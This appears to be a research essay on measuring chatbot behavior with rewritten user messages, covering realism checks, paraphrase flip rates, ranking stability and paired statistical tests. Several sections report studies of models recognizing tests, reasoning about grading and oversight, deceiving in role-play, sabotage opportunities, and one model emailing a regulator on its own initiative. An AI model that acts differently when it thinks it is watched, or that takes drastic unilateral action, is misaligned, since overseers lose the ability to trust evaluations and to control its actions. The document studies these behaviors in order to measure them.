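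To avoid selection on the outcome, the evaluator can keep every rewrite that passes checks on its text, regardless of how the models reply. When the behavior is rare, this requires many test runs, because most of the rewrites will never trigger it. Saving the discarded rewrites and testing a random sample of them takes fewer runs. In the invented example, about 7.5% of new replies to the 895 discarded rewrites would show the behavior. Weighting the kept and discarded groups by size gives 0.105 × 36.4% + 0.895 × 7.5%, or about 10.5%, which is the rate for all the rewrites.

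If the evaluator does select on the outcome, the models that choose the messages should stay out of the ranking.

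## Whether people or models can tell a rewritten message from a real one

Evaluators often defend a rewrite by showing that nobody can tell it from a real message. This addresses the worry that a model will notice artificial wording and behave as it does in tests, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered the original message similarly. The results are also easy to misread, because a score far below chance is as much evidence that judges can distinguish the two kinds of message as a score far above it.

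### A score below chance

Huang and colleagues gave seven people two surveys of ten questions each. Every question showed a real message next to a rewrite, and the person had to say which one a human had written. The rewrites in one survey had passed Claude Opus 4.6's naturalness filter, and those in the other had failed it.

| Rewrites in the survey | Correct answers per person, out of 10 | Total correct | Chance of a total this low from guessing |
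|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the filter | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 20 of 70 (29%) | about 0.0002 |
| Failed the filter | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 25 of 70 (36%) | about 0.01 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the accepted rewrites are indistinguishable from real messages. But people who can't tell two things apart have to guess, and guessing would give about 35 correct answers out of 70. If every answer were a coin flip, the chance of 20 or fewer correct answers would be:

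[C(70, 0) + C(70, 1) + … + C(70, 20)] / 2⁷⁰ ≈ 0.0002

Here C(70, *k*) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* of the 70 answers right. Reversing all of the seven people's answers would have made 50 of the 70 right. People therefore seem to notice a difference between the messages but misinterpret it, so the rewrites look more human to them than the originals.

The calculation wrongly assumes that the 70 answers are independent. Each person gave ten of them and probably used the same rule of thumb throughout. Treating each person's score as a single observation allows for this, and the average of 2.9 is still more than four standard errors below 5. That is good evidence against "indistinguishable" if different people saw different pairs, but Huang and colleagues don't say whether they did. If all seven people saw the same ten pairs, the evidence is weak, because a few odd originals could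 have misled everyone. In the extreme case, where everyone gave identical answers, the survey would contain only ten independent answers, and guessing gives three or fewer correct out of ten about 17% of the time.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes the same point about simulated people. A judge that picks the wrong text 70% of the time is separating the two kinds well but mislabeling them. The paper suggests that a lack of variety in the machine's text fools both people and model judges. Real messages include one-word greetings, pasted fragments and baffling grammar, while a rewriter tends to produce something close to a typical message. Side by side, the typical message may well look more human than the odd one. A reader would notice how similar the rewrites are only after reading many of them in a row.

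The two surveys also give little evidence that the filter sorts messages the way people do. People did slightly better on the rejected rewrites, but only by about five answers, a difference that chance would typically produce. To support a claim that people can't tell rewrites from originals, an evaluator would need a score close to 50% with a small margin of error. About 400 independent answers, spread over many pairs, would reduce the margin to 5 points.

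### Realistic and clearer than the real thing

A model judge had less trouble in a larger test. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 read WildChat conversations with the last user message hidden and predicted that message. The judge then scored 998 real messages and their reconstructions on how much they sounded like a user. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of the pairs and lower in 11.8%, and the rest were ties. The biggest difference was in how users pace the information they give. This result doesn't show that a judge would recognize a careful paraphrase, because a rewriter can see the original message and GPT-5 couldn't.

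Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared real political messages from public chat logs with prompts made from templates, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", and prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing 20 real examples. Three people and three models each judged 120 sets containing one prompt of each kind, ranking the prompts in each set by how likely a real person was to have typed them.

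| Share of first places | Real | Written by Claude | Templated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.2% | 36.1% | 24.7% |
| Models | 39.5% | 45.0% | 15.5% |

People found Claude's prompts about as realistic as the real ones. Their judgments agreed poorly, at 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so the near-tie may partly reflect their uncertainty. The models' judgments agreed much more (0.65), and the models were better at spotting the templates. But on requests for the chatbot's opinion, the models ranked Claude's prompts first 58.6% of the time and the real ones only 25.7%, mistaking the imitation for the original as the seven people in the other study did.

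The study also shows that two equally realistic sets of prompts can differ in how easy they are to interpret. Annotators tried to identify the political stance each prompt conveyed and what its author wanted. On stance, the human annotators scored 0.97 for Claude's prompts and 0.84 for the real ones, where 1 is perfect. On what the author wanted, they scored 0.82 and 0.49. A chatbot given one of Claude's prompts probably has to guess less about the user, which could change its answer.

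Chalkidis then used the templates and Claude's prompts to measure the political leanings of two chatbots. The two kinds of prompt gave systematically different results for the same chatbot, especially when the user's stance was neutral. The real prompts were too unevenly spread across topics and stances to provide a third measurement. So although Claude's prompts look more realistic than the templates, we don't know whether they show more accurately how the chatbots answer real users.

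### How often models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognize that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or give the answer it expects the tester to want. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as real or an evaluation. Two monitors read GPT-5.2's reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The other looked for metagaming, which OpenAI defines in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) as reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task's scenario.

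| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector calls it an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

In replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 wrote a new reply to real messages. All three rates for these conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones, so the detector flagged at most about 14% of the replayed conversations. This is strong evidence that replaying real conversations avoids most of the signs that reveal a test.

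These figures are much weaker evidence against rewriting, because none of the traditional tests consisted of rewritten user messages. The tests were mathematics competitions, coding tasks and invented scenarios that tempt a model to cheat or scheme. Williams and colleagues found that the detector relied largely on obvious signs of format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. A paraphrase of someone's message about a lonely evening has neither. The figures don't show whether the detector would flag the paraphrase as rarely as the original, or more often because of its tidy phrasing.

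Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, offers some reassurance that tidy phrasing alone doesn't make a real prompt look like a test. Devbunova trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers, to separate benchmark questions from real user prompts, then tested it on rewrites of the real prompts. The probe labeled 94.5% of them as evaluations when they were rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, but almost none when they were only made more formal.

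The probe also flagged none of the casual dialogue lines it was given from a benchmark, so a low score doesn't prove that a message looks real. It had mainly learned to recognize the format of benchmarks. Devbunova then trained a new probe on data in which format no longer indicated whether a prompt came from a benchmark. The new probe flagged all the dialogue lines and only 7.2% of the reformatted user prompts. Both probes read a single small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and stronger models may pick up subtler signs.

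The detector also flagged about one real conversation in twenty. Many of these came from people who were testing the chatbot's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. A set of rewrites should therefore have about the same rate as its originals, rather than zero. An evaluator can check this by running the same detector on both.

A model that thinks about being graded doesn't necessarily behave better. OpenAI studied an early stage in the training of its o3 model, during which metagaming became more common. In one test scenario, o3 increasingly reasoned about oversight and reward but ended up misbehaving about as often as at the start. An evaluator therefore can't infer from how often a model recognizes a set of rewrites whether the measured rate of a behavior is too high or too low.

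### When a realistic rewrite changes the task

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to measure how much realism changes a model's behavior. They started with 371 role-play scenarios that were obviously tests. In each, the model plays a character with a reason to lie, and another character asks it a question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each scenario in seven ways to make it more natural. A probe scored how much each version resembled real use, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring rewrite if it scored higher than the original.

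Rewriting raised the share of scenarios that the probe counted as resembling real use from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random changes to the sentences raised it only to 15.1%. Six models then answered both versions, and a judge labeled each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal. The share of deceptive answers was about 25 percentage points lower on average for the rewritten scenarios, with drops ranging from 3 points for the smallest model to 39 for Llama 3.3 70B. Xiong and colleagues take this as evidence that models are more deceptive when they think they are being tested, whereas the usual worry is that they are less deceptive.

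The paper's example suggests a simpler explanation. In the original scenario, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame. When the manager asks why, Claude replies in character that the team ran into technical problems, and the judge labels this deceptive. In the rewrite, a user says they missed a deadline and are thinking of shifting the blame, and asks what to tell their manager. Claude advises them to be honest, and the judge labels this honest.

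Claude's task changed between the two versions. In the first it wrote a line for a character whose motive was to lie, and in the second it advised a real person. A model could write the lie and still advise honesty without detecting a test in either case. This problem affects the whole dataset because Claude was also the rewriter, and its instructions were to end each rewrite with the narrator asking a question such as "what should I say when ...?"

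The change also affects refusals, which rose by about 13 points. In another scenario, the model plays an employee who spreads false rumors about a coworker, Emily. In the rewrite, a user asks for help making a colleague think worse of Emily. Refusing to help a real person damage someone's reputation is reasonable, whether or not the model suspects a test. The judge is also told to count a response as a refusal if it discusses honesty instead of attempting an answer, and advice to someone who plans to lie could easily fit that description.

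Xiong and colleagues read all 371 rewrites to confirm that they kept the original intent, but this didn't prevent the change of task. They also found that models stopped being deceptive more often when the probe score had risen more. The change of task could also produce that pattern, if the rewrites that moved furthest from the test format also asked most clearly for advice.

To separate realism from the task, an evaluator would need four versions of each scenario. The table shows invented ones for the missed deadline.

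| | Looks like a test | Looks like a real message |
|---|---|---|
| Speak as the character | You are an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame. Manager: "Why was it late?" Answer: | lets roleplay, ur an employee who missed a deadline n doesnt want the blame. im ur boss. why was it late?? |
| Advise the user | Scenario: An employee missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame. Question: What should the employee tell the manager? | i missed a deadline at work n dont want the blame. what do i tell my boss |

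The published comparison is between the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both realism and task. Comparing the two cells in one row would show the effect of realism, and comparing the two in one column would show the effect of the task. If deception fell only from the top row to the bottom, realism would not have contributed to the drop.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that probes for evaluation awareness give different results when researchers build them from differently worded prompts, and can even rank models differently. Rewriting messages to score well on one probe may therefore improve that score without making the messages look more realistic to other models.

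### Realistic wording and realistic requests

A message can look like a test because of how it is written or what it asks. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes for coding agents in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They collected real sessions in which their colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then had a language model simulate new sessions with tasks taken from the real ones.

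Given a real session and a simulated one side by side, most models picked out the simulation less often than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. As with the seven people, scores below chance don't rule out a consistent difference between real and simulated sessions. Models identified the simulations much more often when the tasks offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and their explanations often mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues suspect this may be partly unavoidable, because the risks they test for arise in situations that are rare in ordinary use.

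The same distinction applies to rewritten messages. More realistic spelling mistakes can make a paraphrase look more authentic, but they can't help much when a targeted rewrite has the user suddenly ask whether the chatbot looks forward to their talks, if the question itself seems staged.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool that tests models in invented conversations. They had a copy of the model under test criticize each simulated message and choose the most realistic version. They then showed the model a finished test and one of 20 real WildChat conversations, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the test 10% of the time before the improvements and 26% afterward. A score of 50% would mean that the two looked equally real. Changing a request to make it less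 suspicious also changes what the test measures.

The more realistic tests followed their original instructions less closely. They also changed which models looked bad, since worrying behavior became more common in three models and less common in GPT-5.5. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after someone bluntly ordered it to ignore wrongdoing and left it no one else to contact. The realistic versions dropped that setup, so they no longer tested the same thing.

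Ahlqvist and colleagues also began 50 simulations with the first message of a real Claude Code session, but models could still usually tell the simulation from the real session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, the simulation was mistaken for the real session less than 20% of the time with either of the two methods for improving realism. Starting with a real message therefore doesn't make a long test realistic if a model has to invent everything that follows.

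### Separate tests for realism and behavior

Messages that look real can still give the wrong rate of a behavior. OpenAI's replayed conversations looked much like real ones to its detector, yet the same method badly underestimated calculator hacking. Petri's invented conversations looked artificial but were still useful, because they ranked models in almost the same order as WildChat messages did.

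Williams and colleagues tested both realism and behavior when they simulated their own company's use of Codex. In a side-by-side comparison, GPT-5.4 at first mistook the simulated ending of a session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in the simulated and real sessions. These similar rates, which the realism score could not have established, justify using the simulation to forecast misbehavior.

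An evaluator with a set of rewrites can run a different test for each question:

| Question | Test | Result to hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Do people take a rewrite for a real message? | Many people judge many different pairs | Close to 50%, neither above nor below |
| Do the rewrites as a group resemble the originals? | Train a classifier on some of both and test it on the rest | Close to 50% |
| Does the model under test recognize the rewrites as a test? | Ask it about originals and rewrites separately | The same rate for both |
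| Does the model behave the same way? | Send it each original and its rewrite, with one judge for both | A small average difference, and few large ones in either direction |

The last test, which compares a model's behavior on the paraphrases and the originals, matters most for a claim about how a chatbot treats real users. If the model behaves the same way on both, clumsy paraphrasing did not harm the measurement, even if the paraphrases did poorly on the other tests. The realism tests are still useful because later models may notice the clumsy wording and react to it.

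## Whether scores and rankings survive a change of wording

In a small experiment, Huang and colleagues sent models both original messages and paraphrases and compared the judge's yes-or-no verdicts. They used 18 originals, two for each of the nine behaviors in their benchmark, and three close paraphrases of each. Six models answered every message, which gave 324 comparisons between an original and a paraphrase. The verdict flipped in 71 of them (21.9%).

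A benchmark's score can stay almost the same while many of its individual verdicts change, so a flip rate of more than a fifth does not by itself show that paraphrasing the test messages changes the score much.

### Flips in both directions

Of the 71 flips, 35 went from no to yes and 36 from yes to no, so the paraphrases lowered the overall rate of yes verdicts by one in 324, or 0.3 percentage points. Balanced flips add more noise than bias to a score, and a larger benchmark reduces noise but not bias. If 22% of verdicts flip and each direction is equally likely, the net change would typically be about 8 verdicts in 324 comparisons, or 2.6 points, and about 26 verdicts in 3,000 comparisons, or 0.9 points.

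The experiment is too small to rule out a bias of a few points, especially since all 324 comparisons come from 18 messages. Huang and colleagues also report the directions of the flips only for the six models together. GPT-4o had 21 flips in 54 comparisons, and GPT-5.4 had 7. If 16 of GPT-4o's flips had gone from no to yes and 5 the other way, its rate would have risen by 20 points, and the other five models could still have balanced the totals at 35 and 36.

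Flip rates also varied widely between behaviors. The table shows the rates for five of the nine, and how well three judge models agreed with one another on replies in the full benchmark (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

| Behavior | Flips in 36 comparisons | Agreement between pairs of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonging the conversation (engagement hooks) | 14 (38.9%) | 0.38 to 0.66 |
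| Claiming emotions | 11 (30.6%) | 0.69 to 0.77 |
| Deferring to the user | 10 (27.8%) | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Flattery | 4 (11.1%) | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Human-like speech | 3 (8.3%) | 0.24 to 0.55 |

Vague definitions could explain the flips on engagement hooks, where the judges often disagree. They don't explain the overall pattern, because human-like speech has the weakest agreement and the fewest flips. How often a model shows a behavior may matter more, since a behavior it almost always or almost never shows has little room to flip. Each row is based on only two original messages, so the differences could also come from those particular messages.

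### Flips without any rewording

Some verdicts would flip even if the evaluator sent the original message twice. In this benchmark, models normally give one reply per message at a temperature of 0.7, which allows the reply to vary. Huang and colleagues don't report how often verdicts flipped when they reran the unchanged messages, so their 21.9% combines the effect of wording with ordinary variation.

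Ordinary variation between replies to the same message could account for all of it. If a model shows a behavior in reply to a message with probability *p*, two independent replies get different verdicts with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 21.9% when *p* = 12.5%.

Now let *q* be the chance of the behavior in reply to the paraphrase. The verdicts on the original and the paraphrase differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates, 2*p*(1 − *p*) and 2*q*(1 − *q*), leaves:

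extra flips due to wording = (*p* − *q*)²

Suppose a paraphrase raises the chance of a behavior from 30% to 50%. Verdicts on the two versions would differ 50% of the time (the flip rate). Verdicts would also differ between two runs of the same wording, 42% of the time for the original and 50% for the paraphrase, for an average of 46%. The 20-point change in the model's behavior therefore adds only 4 points to the flip rate. An evaluator who reran only the original would calculate an increase of 8 points, so the baseline should include reruns of both versions. Even with that baseline, the flip rate is a poor measure of how much the wording matters, and comparing how often the behavior occurs under each wording is more informative.

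Other studies confirm that verdicts change without any rewording. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports sending 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 32% of the requests, the model refused under some combinations but not others. This figure isn't comparable with Huang and colleagues' flip rate, because a difference is much more likely among 20 replies than between two.

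The judge can also add flips. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small judge models sometimes changed their verdicts on identical input, even at a temperature of zero, the setting that should make them most consistent. The flip rates were 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Huang and colleagues also ran their judge at zero, but they used a different, stronger model.

In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked models with web search to recommend products, using rewordings such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (customer management software). They measured the overlap between two lists as the share of brands in either list that appeared in both. As a baseline, they reran the same question and found an average overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its settings. Two cosmetic rewordings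 gave 0.29, with a margin of error of about 0.07. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model given the same question had an overlap of 0.33, so changing a word or two altered the list about as much as switching between the two companies' models.

Wording clearly mattered there, although the baseline and the paraphrases came from different sets of questions. Web search probably made the effect larger, because a small change in the question can bring up different pages. Most messages about a lonely evening don't involve a search, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

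### Originals and rewrites in the same benchmark

For the full benchmark, Huang and colleagues calculated each model's violation rate separately on the 322 originals and the 647 targeted rewrites. Across 26 models, the correlation between the two rates was 0.92. The table shows the 11 models for which they list both rates, in percent.

| Model | Originals | Rewrites | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
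| Grok 4.7 | 14.6 | 13.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.2 | 19.7 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 27.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.9 | 30.1 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 35.6 | 34.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33.5 | 26.5 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 42.2 | 39.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.8 | 28.1 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.9 | 30.8 | 33.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.1 | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3 | 44.0 | 43.8 |

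Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra have the two lowest rates on both sets, far below Grok 3's overall rate of 67.3%. Large gaps like these produce most of the high correlation. The correlation is only about 0.42 among the last eight models in the table, whose rates on the originals lie within 12 points of one another.

Several of these models change places in the ranking when the messages are rewritten. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1.4 points below GPT-5.4 on the originals but 9.1 points above it on the rewrites. The 1.4-point gap could be chance, but the 10.5-point swing probably isn't, even allowing for the fact that several checks often share one message.

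The benchmark's overall ranking mostly follows the rewrites, because they supply 2,187 of the 3,147 checks, or 69%. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore finishes 6 points ahead of GPT-5.4. The two would tie if the originals made up about 87% of the checks. The first column is the better guide for readers who care most about messages that people actually typed, although its smaller sample makes it less precise.

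The two sets also differ in their source messages and topics, so these results don't show that wording caused the swing. Casual small talk makes up nearly half of the originals but, judging from the published totals, only about 8% of the rewrites. The proportions are roughly reversed for personal development.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the topics explain part of the pattern. The rewrites provoke more violations on six of the nine behaviors, especially a chatbot's failure to say it is an AI when a user treats it as a person. GPT models fail this way in 67% of checks on average, and Claude models in 36%, so messages that draw out this failure more effectively would hurt GPT models' results more. The explanation is plausible, but it could hold whether the rewrites provoke more violations because of their topics, the rewriter's phrasing or the choice of source messages.

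### Reweighting by topic

Giving each topic the same weight in both sets is a partial remedy. Suppose a benchmark covers only two topics, and a model has the following invented rates.

| | Share of originals | Rate on originals | Share of rewrites | Rate on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 80% | 40% | 20% | 42% |
| Personal development | 20% | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| Overall | | 36% | | 28.4% |

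The overall rates suggest that the model behaves better on rewrites, by 7.6 points. Yet it behaves worse on the rewrites within each topic. To correct for the difference in topics, the evaluator applies the originals' shares to the rewrites' rates:

0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 25% = 38.6%

The rewrites now score 2.6 points higher than the originals instead of 7.6 points lower. An evaluator could do the same with Huang and colleagues' data, using their 13 topics.

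Reweighting can't make the source messages comparable within a topic. The originals led ChatGPT to break a rule in casual conversation, while the rewrites were made from near-misses. Two messages can both count as small talk even though one is a greeting and the other asks whether the chatbot gets lonely.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because only about 50 of the 647 rewrites are small talk and they would carry nearly half the weight. Huang and colleagues also labeled topics after the rewriting, so if a rewriter turned small talk into a question about self-improvement, the message would be labeled with its new topic. Reweighting would then remove part of the effect the evaluator wanted to measure.

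### Scoring many wordings

Researchers who study exam-style benchmarks have long known that a score from a single wording can be misleading. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) proposed testing models with many versions of the instructions. They recommended averaging scores over the versions to measure a model's robustness, but comparing each model's best version when choosing one to build a product on, since the developer controls the instructions. Developers can't control how users write, so for real user messages the best version is irrelevant and the average is useful only if the versions resemble what people type.

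Testing every question with every version of the prompt requires many model replies. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, which tests only some of the combinations and uses statistical patterns in the results to estimate the rest. This gives a spread of scores across more than 100 versions. According to Jack and colleagues, the method needs roughly as many replies as two ordinary evaluations.

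These methods vary a template, which is the instruction that surrounds every question in the test. Messages from users have no shared template, so the evaluator has to reword each one separately. Whether the effects average out depends on whether they are specific to a message or common to a whole style of writing. In a simplified version of the model in Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, the error from wording has this variance:

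*s*² / *V* + *m*² / (*N* × *V*)

Suppose a style of wording typically changes scores by 3 points across all messages, and by a further 20 points on any particular message. If one rewriter handles 600 messages in one style, the message-specific effects average out to about 20/√600, or 0.8 points, but the effect of the style remains 3 points, however many messages are added. Wording each message in three unrelated styles would reduce that to about 1.7 points. A rewriter's habits act like a style, so using several rewriters also helps.

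A benchmark with a single question can't average out the effects of wording across messages. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to imagine a creature on an alien planet and scores how novel the answers are. It also tested five other wordings, with ten replies per model to each. Scores under the standard wording correlated at 0.97 with those under one paraphrase, but only 0.66 with those under another, which used "envision" and "alien world". Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 with the standard wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the others. Collecting ten replies to a single wording doesn't show how much scores depend on that wording.

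Results on larger benchmarks are more reassuring about rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. On average, models changed their answer between wordings on 15% to 30% of the questions. The models always chose their most probable answer, so random variation between replies can't explain the changes.

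Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, including 28 of the 34 on the MMLU exam questions. This may be partly because they had seen the original wording in training. But the order of the models barely changed. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so without ties, more than 95% of the pairs of models kept their order. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were easy to tell apart.

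*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested changes such as typing errors, extra punctuation and paraphrases on several benchmarks. A single change altered the ranking of six models in 63% of cases. That figure includes even a swap between two neighboring models, which leaves the rank correlation at 0.94, so it doesn't contradict the high tau in the other study.

Paraphrases did less harm than most of the other changes, but the harm varied by model. On multiple-choice questions, the worst type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues suspect that paraphrasing by a language model may make some questions easier, either because it standardizes the language or because models handle model-written text better. They ran each test once, so they treat their estimate of the variation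 due to wording as an upper limit.

### How much comes from the scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. Older scoring methods look for an answer in an exact format or compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options. If a new instruction leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", the software may mark a correct answer wrong.

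One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, and compared older scoring methods with a judge model that scores answers by their meaning. On a set of science questions, switching to the judge model cut the typical variation in Gemma 2's accuracy between templates from 28 points to 0.5. For the four models scored both ways, it raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

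Messing found the same problem in one of five MMLU templates. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many replies before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that template. Across the other four, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording explained 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. Including the fifth template and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%.

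Better scoring doesn't remove all the instability in single answers. When people checked a sample of answers from Hua and colleagues' experiment, the result changed at least once across the 12 templates for 27% of the questions. As with Huang and colleagues' flips, the average was stable even though individual results changed.

The argument also applies less well to benchmarks of chatbot behavior. Huang and colleagues use a judge that scores replies by meaning, so rigid matching can't have caused their flips. Rewording a question with a correct answer shouldn't change what counts as a good reply, but a paraphrase of a message about loneliness may call for a slightly different reply, and a judge is right to reflect that difference in its scores.

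### A paired test of scores and rankings

The paired comparison from the first section can also show whether rewriting changes a ranking, if it includes several models and repeated replies.

1. Choose originals at random from those that the benchmark would use, and write at least one rewrite of each.
2. Send both versions to several models, with the same settings, and collect several new replies to each.
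3. Have one judge apply the same instructions to all the replies.
4. For each model and message, subtract the share of replies showing the behavior on the original from the share on the rewrite. The average over all messages is the rewriting effect for that model.
5. Subtract one model's rewriting effect from another's. The result is the interaction between model and wording, which shows whether rewriting favors one of them.

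The evaluator needs to collect new replies to the original messages. If they reused the bad replies that got those messages selected, rewriting would seem to improve the model's behavior even if it had no effect.

The precision of the test depends on the number of messages *N* and the number of replies *R* to each version. Let *t* be the typical amount by which the true effect of rewriting varies from message to message, and let *v* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over messages and versions, which measures how unpredictable the replies are. Then:

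variance of the average effect = (*t*² + 2*v* / *R*) / *N*

Suppose *v* is 0.10, *t* is about 14 points and the average effect is close to zero. With one reply per version, about 22% of verdicts would flip, close to the rate Huang and colleagues found. Random variation would cause 20 of those 22 points and wording the other 2. The table shows the resulting 95% margin of error for one model.

| Messages | Replies to each version | Total replies | Margin of error |
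|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 600 | 5.3 points |
| 300 | 5 | 3,000 | 2.8 points |
| 300 | 20 | 12,000 | 2.0 points |
| 1,500 | 1 | 3,000 | 2.4 points |

For the same total number of replies, 1,500 messages with one reply per version give a better estimate than 300 messages with five. But suitable original messages are scarce, and an evaluator who has only 322 can still improve the estimate by collecting more replies per version. Even unlimited replies to 300 messages, however, would leave a margin of error of 1.6 points.

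Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in their answers is usually the main source of error. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, an ordinary comparison can detect a difference between two models only if it is at least about 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

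The interaction, or the difference between two models' rewriting effects, is harder to estimate than one model's effect because it includes random variation from both. With 300 messages and five replies per version, the margin of error would be 3.2 points if rewriting a message affected both models equally, and 3.9 if the effects were unrelated. Either margin is small enough to investigate the 10.5-point swing between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.4. When both models answer the rewrites and the messages they were rewritten from, the interaction should be similar to the swing if rewriting caused it, and close to zero if the choice of source messages did.

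With more than two models, the evaluator can test all the interactions together by shuffling. The evaluator randomly shuffles each message's differences from step 4 among the models, then recalculates every model's average difference. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how far apart the averages would typically be if rewriting affected all the models alike. A wider spread in the real data is evidence that some models are more sensitive to rewriting than others.

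The interaction between model and prompt can account for a sizable part of the variation in results. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models 10 prompts and scored the originality of the models' ideas. The choice of model explained 41% of the variation, the prompt 36%, the interaction 12% and differences between repeated replies 11%. The prompts used different strategies for getting creative answers, so paraphrases would probably have a smaller effect.

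Rewrites of the same message are related, as are checks on the same reply, and the margins of error also have to account for this. Jack and colleagues did so by repeatedly drawing whole groups of related questions at random and recalculating the result each time. For user messages, each group would contain an original message, all its rewrites and all the replies to them.

Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the sources of error before running the full test. In a safety benchmark, the choice of judge and its interactions explained 73% of the uncertainty, while the wording of the judge's instructions by itself explained less than 0.5%. In such a case, adding a second judge would help more than adding another wording of the instructions. The study didn't reword the users' messages, so an evaluator's own pilot should include reworded messages.

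Before running the full test, the evaluator should decide how large an effect would matter. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that rewriting is harmless, because the test may have been too small. Suppose model B's rate is 6 points higher than model A's on the originals, and rewriting changes that gap by −1 point, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. The gap on the rewrites would then be between 1.1 and 8.9 points, so A still ranks ahead on these messages. If the gap on the originals were only 1.4 points, the same change and margin would leave the order on the rewrites uncertain.
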